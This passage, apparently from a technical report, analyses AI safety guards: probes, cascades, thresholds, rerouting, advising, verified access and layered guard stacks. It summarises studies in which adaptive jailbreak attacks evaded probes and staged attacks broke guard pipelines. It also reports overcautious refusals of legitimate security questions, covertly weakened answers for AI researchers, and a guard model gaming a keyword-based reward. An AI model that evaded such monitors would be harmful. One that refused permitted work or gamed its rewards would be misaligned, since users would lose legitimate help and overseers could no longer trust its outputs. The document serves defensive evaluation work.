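How a probe combines its scores matters even more when the text is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes that look for cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that hid a request in very large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

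| How the guard reaches its score | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until the probe misses it. Taking the highest running average fixes this, but a million-token prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. The probe in the third row also learns which tokens to give more weight within each window. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

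*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a more recent probe, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small running summary of the conversation at each token, so its score can reflect something the user wrote much earlier. To deal more directly with the problem of harmless openings, the researchers also had a language model divide each training conversation into passages and label each one separately.

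In a matched comparison, probes trained with a label for each passage were much better at locating harm than probes trained with one label per conversation. The latter were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. A developer who wants to stop a reply at the right moment therefore needs different training data from one who only wants to find harmful conversations afterwards.

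In long sessions where the target model used software tools, the finished probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of data. The two were nearly equal at identifying which sessions were harmful, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models separated harmful from harmless slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

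The probe did not always raise an alarm in time. Across 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came during the first harmful passage 1,586 times, after it 795 times and before it 279 times. The probe raised no alarm in the other 168 sessions.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had carried out against Beam. The share that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, as in the test of Anthropic's.

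### Ties to one target model

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the activations of the model it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of the target model represents information, so updating the model may make the probe unreliable. An external guard reads text, so it can be moved to a new target model more easily, though its developer should still retest it.

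A probe also needs access to the target model's internals, which a business that rents a model through a public interface normally doesn't have. The method in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the target model's probabilities for the first token of its reply, and it carries over between models.

### A good detector that stopped no attacks

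A probe's results on ordinary prompts can be very misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They measured how well the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

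The probe reached 0.933, and at its chosen threshold it blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran an automated attack that put different framing sentences in front of the same requests and could check each version against the probe. The probe blocked none of the 300 resulting prompts. Their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still fail this way because AUROC covers only the prompts in the test. A high value means that the probe separates ordinary harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones. An attacker looks for prompts unlike either group, and here the added sentences moved the scores into the probe's usual range for harmless text.

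The attacker's knowledge of the probe doesn't fully explain the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 attack prompts from eight searches, only one of which had targeted this probe, and the probe blocked 30 of them. When the target model was Llama 2, which refuses more readily, a similar probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. But without any safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48, so the probe mostly stopped attacks that would have failed anyway.

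The probe's threshold did not carry over well to other harmless text either. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set it to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, which are similar in subject to the harmful ones. A second probe, on an early layer, seems to have learned mostly to recognise topics, since it was better at telling two harmless collections apart (0.866) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643).

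Google's probes had a milder version of the same problem. On jailbreaks made with publicly known methods, the attention probe in the table above missed 2.4% of attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 8.7%. When another model rewrote each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

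Unlike the probe that failed completely, Anthropic's probe reads every layer instead of one, and it continues to read during the reply, when an attacker has less control over the text. These differences probably help, but the 1.4% result doesn't show how much, because those attackers were not responding to the probe. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for production, a high probe score sends the exchange to an external guard, and the final decision depends on both scores.

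## From a score to an action: blocking, escalating, rerouting and advising

Every guard produces a score, and the developer has to decide what the system does with it. The simplest rule is to block everything that scores above a single threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of moving the threshold. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question, such as whether a prompt is harmful, with a probability. They put Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and sent 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones with alarming wording, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

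Without a guard, the target model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.765, these rates were 4.6% and 4.0%. The higher threshold let through 17 more harmless prompts and 16 more harmful ones. The study counts any reply that isn't a refusal as an answer. This slightly overstates the harm, since a co-author read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and judged six of them safe.

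Raising the threshold lets more harmful prompts through, and how many more depends on the test set. Of the harmful prompts, 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful requests, and their average score was 0.98. The other 200 came from XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with similarly worded harmful ones, and their average was 0.87. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.765, the share of harmful XSTest prompts that got an answer rose from 7.5% to 14.5%, while the share for AdvBench stayed below 1%. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would therefore conclude that raising the threshold does almost no harm.

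In principle, the threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the score is the true probability p that an exchange is harmful, a missed harm costs H and a false refusal costs F. Blocking is then worthwhile if p · H is greater than (1 − p) · F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + H)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the system should block anything with a probability of harm above 0.01. But a guard's score may not be an accurate probability, and nobody can reliably quantify how much worse it is to help someone build a weapon than to refuse a harmless request. Developers can instead set a limit on false refusals and catch as much harm as possible within it, as Sharma and colleagues did. This calculation also leaves out how attackers respond to a stricter guard.

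### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful exchanges are so rare that most of the exchanges flagged by even a very accurate guard are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 950 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

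In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, and the guard flags a share r of the harmful ones and f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are right is:

r · π / (r · π + f · (1 − π))

Catching every harmful exchange would raise the share of flags that are right only from 16% to about 17%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 28%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, over 99.9% of the same guard's flags would be right, so a benchmark can be very misleading about how reliable a guard's flags are in use.

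Published guards often have much higher false-positive rates than this invented one, at least on difficult material. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six guards on 417 plainly worded harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on the same topics. They also used a separate set of jailbreaks to measure how long each guard took to check an exchange.

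| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

PromptGuard caught every harmful prompt because it flagged everything. The other guards would probably flag a much smaller share of harmless questions in ordinary traffic, where few of them resemble harmful ones. But in the invented service, five out of six flagged exchanges are harmless, so whatever the system does after a flag mostly affects innocent users.

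### Cascades and their cost

The o3 model was among the most accurate guards in that comparison, but it cost almost a cent per exchange. Checking 10 million exchanges would cost about $96,000, nearly all of it spent on harmless traffic. A cascade avoids most of this cost because the expensive guard checks only the exchanges that a cheap one passes to it.

If the cheap guard costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap guard passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is:

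C = c₁ + e · c₂

Suppose the cheap guard costs a third as much to run as the expensive one and passes on 10% of exchanges. Together they cost 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, of what it would cost to run the expensive guard on everything. The cheap guard accounts for 77% of this, so making it cheaper saves more than passing on fewer exchanges.

The first guard can raise many false alarms without much harm, because an alarm leads to another check and not to a refusal. Its misses are more serious, because the second guard never reads those exchanges. If the first guard sends 98% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second flags 97% of those, the cascade catches about 95%. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a cascade with roughly these compute requirements, they therefore set the first guard's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

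Their cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. Newer guard models and better engineering had already cut the cost of the expensive guard to a third, so the cascade itself cut the remaining cost by a little under half. That is somewhat less than the saving calculated from the one third and the 10%, probably because both figures are rounded. The saving did not noticeably weaken the defence. Paid attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier, which is almost the same rate.

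In the production version, a linear probe replaces the lightweight guard and uses almost no compute, so the system's total compute depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe escalates. In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which guards score exchanges without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, and the system flagged 0.05%, or 5 in every 10,000 exchanges, for refusal.

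The formula now gives a compute requirement of about 0.055 instead of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving over the earlier cascade that the researchers report. The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate was slightly higher than the earlier cascade's 0.036%.

For escalated exchanges, the final score is a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

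z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 0.85. The classifier lowers the score considerably, but the probe's score still counts. An exchange that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the classifier, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe can get past the whole cascade.

### Checking the reply when the prompt is unclear

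A system can also handle an uncertain score by letting the target model answer and then judging the answer. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested this with two thresholds for the prompt. Prompts that scored below 0.3 went straight through, and Jev blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the target model wrote a reply, and Jev scored the reply before releasing it.

This arrangement refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and answered 5.6% of harmful ones, compared with 10.8% and 2.4% for a single threshold of 0.5. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 also brought refusals of harmless prompts down to 4.0%, but it answered only 4.6% of harmful prompts and did not require checking any replies.

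Better tuning helped a little. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 for the prompt and 0.45 for the reply, the system answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, again with 4.0% false refusals, and only 3% of all prompts needed the extra check. But the researchers had chosen these thresholds using the same prompts they tested on. When they tuned both designs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, each answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of harmless ones. In the best two-threshold version, the two prompt thresholds were equal, so it never checked a reply.

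The check on replies was not very accurate. With the original thresholds, Jev reviewed 79 replies and blocked 13, and a co-author judged six of the blocked replies to be safe. One of those six answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show, which would have passed the single threshold of 0.5. Jev saw only the reply and not the question, which may explain some of these errors. The check also delays replies to borderline questions.

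### Answering with a weaker model

Like Claude Fable 5.2, the original Fable 5 sent flagged requests to a weaker model, in its case Claude Opus 4.8. These included suspected attempts at distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal.

Rerouting makes false alarms less serious, so a developer can accept more of them. This lowers F in the formula above, and with it the best threshold. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a refusal, and rerouting makes a false alarm only a quarter as bad, the threshold drops from 0.01 to about 0.0025. This assumes that the weaker model does no harm with the requests it receives.

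Anthropic set its guards very strictly at launch and rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company expected fewer harmless requests to go to Opus as testing continued. When it loosened the biology guard in August, Anthropic said users would notice the difference most on everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

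Rerouting sends an attacker to a weaker but still capable model. That model has its own training and safeguards, but rerouting mainly limits the attacker's gain to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's published cybersecurity tests in which Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks do not measure this gain, because the company had set the system to block flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus.

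Users may also not realise that they are getting a worse answer. Anthropic told users when a request about cybersecurity or biology went to Opus, but Fortune (2026) reported that it had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for research on building advanced language models, and dropped the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's system card. The company apologised and said that these requests would visibly go to Opus as well.

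In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the forum user frb reposted a statement from Anthropic's developer account that gives a security argument for secrecy. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause few false positives. Notifying users that a safeguard has acted gives an attacker with black-box access a useful signal. But without a notice, a researcher could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work and draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

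### Advising the target model

A guard can also warn the target model and let it decide how to respond. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard called GuardAdvisor to label a prompt and explain any concern in a sentence or two. The system adds this explanation to the prompt before the target model answers. If a user asks for an explicit story, for instance, the advice can lead the model to write a romantic scene that its developer's rules allow, whereas a blocking guard would have refused the request.

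The researchers assembled over 208,000 examples from more than 55 public datasets and used about 200,000 of them for training. Some of the harmless examples contain typing errors or ask for something the model can't do, such as look up live weather. GuardAdvisor learned to comment on these problems too. The researchers first trained it to imitate labelled explanations, which made it overcautious, and then used reinforcement learning. An early reward only checked for keywords, so the guard could score well by labelling a prompt harmless and then explaining why it was harmful. The researchers replaced this reward with a language model that checked whether the label and explanation agreed.

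GuardAdvisor handled 95.1% of harmless test prompts and 86% of harmful ones correctly, so about one harmful prompt in seven would get no suitable warning. The figures for WildGuard, an ordinary blocking guard, were 91.7% and 89.1%.

The advice improved answers to harmless prompts. A language model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the advice, and rated the advised answer better 63% of the time for prompts with noisy text and 69% of the time for prompts that tested honesty about the model's limits. The main risk of the approach is that the target model gives a harmful answer despite a warning, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

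They offer a mathematical bound instead. Let β be the probability that the target model breaks the rules even though the guard has warned it. If R is the expected harm from each system, then:

R(advising) ≤ R(blocking) + β

The bound holds because the two systems differ only on flagged prompts, where a blocking guard does no harm and an advised model fails with probability at most β. Huang and colleagues argue that clear explanations make β very small. Forcing the model to refuse flagged prompts would reduce β to zero, but this is equivalent to blocking them.

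A developer can estimate β by testing the target model on N flagged prompts. With 95% confidence, the true value is at most the observed failure rate plus √(ln 40 / 2N). Even if the model fails on none of 1,000 prompts, this upper bound is about 4.3%. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones. The warning is also only text in the prompt, and a jailbreak that has overcome the target model's training may overcome the warning too.

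Advising adds little delay. GuardAdvisor takes about 22 milliseconds, while the two target models took 842 and 1,011 milliseconds to answer a harmless prompt. Total time rose by 2% to 3% when one prompt in a thousand was harmful, and by 8% to 10% when one in ten was, because each harmful prompt needs a second answer. These figures appear to leave out second answers caused by false alarms. If the guard wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, as it did in the accuracy test, the increase with one harmful prompt in a thousand would be closer to 7%.

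### Dividing the work among several agents

*AegisLLM*, by Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, splits the job among four agents, each with its own instructions. An orchestrator classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. Safe prompts go to a responder, which writes an answer, and unsafe ones go to a deflector, which declines. An evaluator then checks the responder's answer. If it finds a problem, the prompt goes back to the orchestrator along with the evaluator's objection, and the orchestrator can then send the prompt to the deflector.

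All four agents can run on the same language model. To improve the system without changing the model's weights, an automatic optimiser rewrites an agent's instructions and swaps the examples in them, based on how well the agent classifies labelled prompts.

With Llama 3 8B, AegisLLM reduced the average harmfulness of answers to the StrongREJECT jailbreaks from 0.078 to 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fully refused 7.9% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 7.1% for the unprotected model. Llama Guard 3 gave almost the same protection (0.039) but refused 13.9% of the harmless prompts. AegisLLM may have had an advantage because its optimiser had used samples from both benchmarks, while Llama Guard 3 had not been adapted to them.

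Cai and colleagues also took the 15 attacks that worked best against the unprotected model and showed the system five examples each of some of them. After seeing examples of five attacks, it refused 60.7% of prompts across all 15, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar attacks. After seeing examples of all 15, it still refused only 73%, while false refusals had risen from 8.7% to 10.3%.

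Dividing the work among agents takes more computation, because even a harmless prompt passes through three of them. If the evaluator flags a problem, the system also has to call the orchestrator and deflector. Agents that run on the same model may also miss the same problems.

An overcautious evaluator can block a good answer, as in a demonstration by Cai and colleagues. A user asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator correctly lets the question through, and the responder describes the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard framework for explaining how attacks unfold. The evaluator flags the answer for laying out the stages of an attack, and the user gets a refusal. The paper presents this as a success, but a security trainer would probably consider the answer legitimate.

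### What false refusals cost security workers

Security workers are especially likely to run into false refusals because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A defender, for example, has to find a program's vulnerabilities before fixing them. Anthropic classes such requests as ambiguous and sets its guards on Fable 5 to block them along with clearly harmful ones.

Xin and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in older guards. For example, guards wrongly flagged a harmless request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely, which a technician might need. Its harmful counterpart was a request for instructions on hacking one with ransomware.

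As with difficult chemistry questions, a low average error rate can hide a high rate in one subject. In the invented service with 5,000 false flags, suppose that security work makes up one exchange in a thousand but receives half of the false flags. The guard would then wrongly flag a quarter of security questions, although its overall false-flag rate is still 0.05%.

Such refusals may not keep much from attackers. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cybersecurity guard and used the model to find vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The new guard that blocks this technique therefore withholds something attackers can get elsewhere, while programmers face more false alarms.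 Anthropic blocks such material anyway, as part of its safety margin.

### Verified access

AI companies have responded by loosening the guards for people who prove who they are. This gives the companies information that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain kind of request mean harm, but only 0.1% of verified defenders who send it do. With the threshold of 0.01 (1%) from the earlier example, the system should block the request from the general public and answer it for verified defenders.

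OpenAI says that under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, its classifiers refuse fewer requests from defenders it has vetted and approved, while still restricting requests that could cause real harm. *Cyber Safety*, the company's guide for developers, explains that individuals can verify their identity online and that companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need still more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI acknowledges that its system sometimes flags legitimate work, or even work unrelated to security, and says it wants very few users to need special access.

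Anthropic removes some guards for certain groups of users. At launch, the cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in its Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. The company planned a separate scheme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity, so an account stolen from a biologist would be of little use for hacking.

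Any such scheme is vulnerable to stolen accounts, since whoever controls a verified account gets its privileges. OpenAI, which now calls its programme Daybreak Access, says individuals should check their identity verification, hardware security keys and stronger account protection, among other things. These measures make an account harder to steal, but they can't stop an approved person from misusing it. They also make access harder for students and independent researchers, who may have no employer to apply on their behalf.

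A company has to set up user verification before it needs it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

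## Whether several guards protect better than one

A developer can loosen its guards for people it trusts through verified access and add more guards for everyone else. Safeguards that apply to the same exchange form a guard stack, and an attacker has to get past all of them.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how often several safety methods would all fail together. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. That is far better than a single method that fails 1% of the time. But if the ten always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, which is no better than using one of them alone. The benefit of using several guards therefore depends on whether they fail on different inputs.

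### What shared misses cost

Suppose two guards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful exchanges they read. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the guards always miss the same exchanges. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that both guards miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the share that independent guards would both miss, and the remaining term is the excess caused by correlation. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes. For two guards that each miss 10%, it gives the following results.

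| Correlation ρ | Both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the correlation between two guards' misses is 0.5, both guards miss together more than five times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The second guard still nearly halves the harm that gets through, so it may well be worth having. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would badly overestimate the protection.

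A low correlation can also be misleading when one guard is much better than the other. If one misses 2% and the other 20%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the weaker guard misses everything the stronger one misses.

Guards refuse fewer harmless requests in total when their false refusals overlap. Two guards that each refuse 5% of harmless requests together refuse 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only about 7.4% if the correlation is 0.5. A guard that differs a lot from the existing ones may therefore catch more harm but also refuse more harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

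### How much guards overlap

Several guards usually do better than one against published jailbreaks. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tried could be detected by at least one of their filters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of guards against five attacks chosen because they worked on models without guards. As output guards, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67% and WildGuard by 71%. Together they reduced it by 84%, compared with about 90% if their misses had been independent. Adding two more guards raised the reduction to 88%, compared with about 97% under independence. The estimates for independent misses are rough because they are based on averages over the five attacks.

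Luo and Han also tested larger stacks on newer models. Five guards and a modified prompt stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and reduced attack success on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 96%. Two small input guards alone reduced attack success by 90% and 85%, respectively. But the larger stack refused about 8% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, compared with 1.2% for the smaller one. Without guards, neither model refused any of these prompts.

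In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the correlation between five guards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as commands to run on a computer. Four were general language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. The test included 560 actions that a guard should block.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

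Using judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. A DeepSeek judge shared misses with the Claude and GPT judges about as often as the Claude judges did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside safety. When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and this happens more with more accurate models. The errors of guards built on language models may therefore overlap more as the models improve.

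The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a cloud-computing set they had not been written for, so a guard can be independent of the others and still catch little. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A guard's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack.

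Nobody adapted the dangerous actions to Yang's guards. An attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them, so the correlation might not stay low against such an attacker.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

An adaptive attacker also makes correlation harder to interpret. Researchers often attack each guard separately, record which harmful requests get through and compare the lists. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this comparison answers a different question from the one a developer usually has. They separate three quantities:

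- The overlap in vulnerable requests is how far the same harmful requests can be got past each guard, when the attacker may write a different prompt for each one.
- Joint failure is how often both guards miss the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula above.
- The stack's attack success rate is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together, after adapting to the whole arrangement.

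A system might combine a filter that blocks strange wording with a guard model that judges meaning. A strangely worded version of a harmful request might get past the guard model but not the filter, while a fluent version might get past the filter but not the guard model. The overlap in vulnerable requests is then high, because the same request can get past either safeguard, but joint failure on these two prompts is zero, because neither prompt gets past both.

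The attacker can keep searching for a prompt that is fluent enough to pass the filter and looks innocent enough to pass the guard model. A developer can't learn from either of the earlier measurements whether such a prompt exists or how hard it is to find. The safeguards may also affect one another. For instance, if one rewrites the prompt, the next receives different input than it did when researchers tested it alone.

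### Attacking seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B: an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two linear probes, a filter for improbable wording, a filter for unusual tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that answers several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. They ran an automated search three times against each safeguard to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. They told the search program which safeguard it faced, and it adapted its attack accordingly.

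Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards seem to share weaknesses. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard. Across pairs of runs, the lists of successful requests had an average correlation of 0.62.

No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above the 0.62 average. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62 by at most 0.026, which is within the range of the three estimates behind that average (0.56 to 0.66). Accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average association. The safeguards were far from independent, but the experiment could not show that similarities between them were the reason.

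To measure joint failure, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the filter for unusual tokens blocked 7. The filter for improbable wording and the other probe had a perfect correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. A high correlation can therefore mean that two safeguards have no effect, which researchers can check by running the same prompts with no safeguard.

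The guard model was also the only safeguard that greatly reduced the attack success rate, from 74% to 3%. The majority method reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. With all seven safeguards together, the rate was 2%, too close to the guard model's 3% to show that the other six helped.

The researchers therefore removed the guard model and attacked the remaining six as a stack. The attack succeeded on 57% of attempts, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Counting only the requests that had got past each safeguard separately would have given a prediction of 47%, so more than half of the expected improvement did not appear. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

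### A guard that looked strong against one attack

The guard model did much worse against a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack. It still succeeded on 19% of attempts against the guard model, only slightly less than the 22% it achieved with no safeguard.

The second attack had a smaller budget and, as expected, succeeded much less often than the first against every other safeguard. The choice of attack also changed which safeguard looked best. The system prompt seemed useless against the first attack, but it held the second to a 7% success rate, the lowest of any safeguard. A developer who had used only the first attack might have kept the guard model and discarded the system prompt.

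Under the second attack, two runs without a safeguard had a correlation of 0.30, and again no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation.

### The full stack refused most harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack on 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. The unprotected model failed to answer 8 of them, and adding only the guard model raised that number to 26. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused with at least one of them in place, while the full stack refused 83.

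If every safeguard only blocked or allowed prompts, the stack would have refused exactly those 60. But the refusal-encouraging system prompt and the majority method change how the target model answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack refused 23 prompts that the model had answered when each safeguard was used separately. On a second collection of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

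Adding six safeguards to the guard model raised false refusals from 26% to 83% without measurably improving security against the first attack. A product could not use this stack, but its poor performance is partly due to the researchers' choice of safeguards.

### How far the results carry over

The researchers chose an old target model that is easy to jailbreak, because they could measure whether safeguards fail together only if each one sometimes failed. When they repeated the study on the more cautious Llama 2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without a safeguard, too few to compare pairs reliably. The full stack let no attack through in 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt.

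One result did recur on Llama 2, where testing the safeguards separately again made the stack look safer than it was. Without the guard model, the attack succeeded against the other six safeguards on 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests.

The exact figures are probably a poor guide to current commercial systems. Most of the seven safeguards barely worked against the first attack, and with better ones, each added safeguard could improve protection more. For example, Anthropic's combination of a probe and an external guard missed far fewer recorded attacks than either did alone. The study also covers only single prompts, not long conversations or agents.

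The distinction between the three quantities should apply to other models too, because it doesn't depend on their age or size. Yang's results, which come from much newer models, also support the concern that guards built on language models miss many of the same things. But the method works poorly on guards that miss almost nothing in a test, because there are too few misses to correlate with another guard's, even though an attacker may later find many more.

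### Making a stack harder to take apart

Researchers had found the same problem before language models became common. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues studied neural networks protected by combinations of defences against slightly altered inputs. An attacker who adapted to these combinations, including one that combined three independently developed defences, could still defeat them with small alterations.

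McKenzie and colleagues raised attack success on an open pipeline from 0% to 71% by attacking it in stages, and reached 33% with an attack developed on a different pipeline. In a summary of the work, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their models were probably much smaller than commercial ones and that, unlike Anthropic, they had not generated extensive training data for their guards. They still consider layered defences worthwhile if developers test them with attacks designed for several layers.

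Their main advice is to hide which layer refused a request. Refusals from a guard and from the target model should look alike. One way is to have the target model write the refusal even when a guard made the decision. Response times can also reveal the layer, so the system should run a flagged request through the remaining stages instead of stopping at once.

The target model then processes blocked prompts too, but this should add little computation if the guards flag as little traffic as Anthropic's cascade did in its shadow deployment. A bigger drawback is that legitimate users learn less about what went wrong when all refusals look the same.

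McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to keep their guard models and any closely related models private, to make transferred attacks harder. The advice applies to guards with public weights and to moderation services that anyone can query. A company that uses open guards cannot hide the original model, but it can fine-tune its copy on private data, which should make attacks developed on the public version less likely to work.

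## How to test a guard against an attacker who adapts

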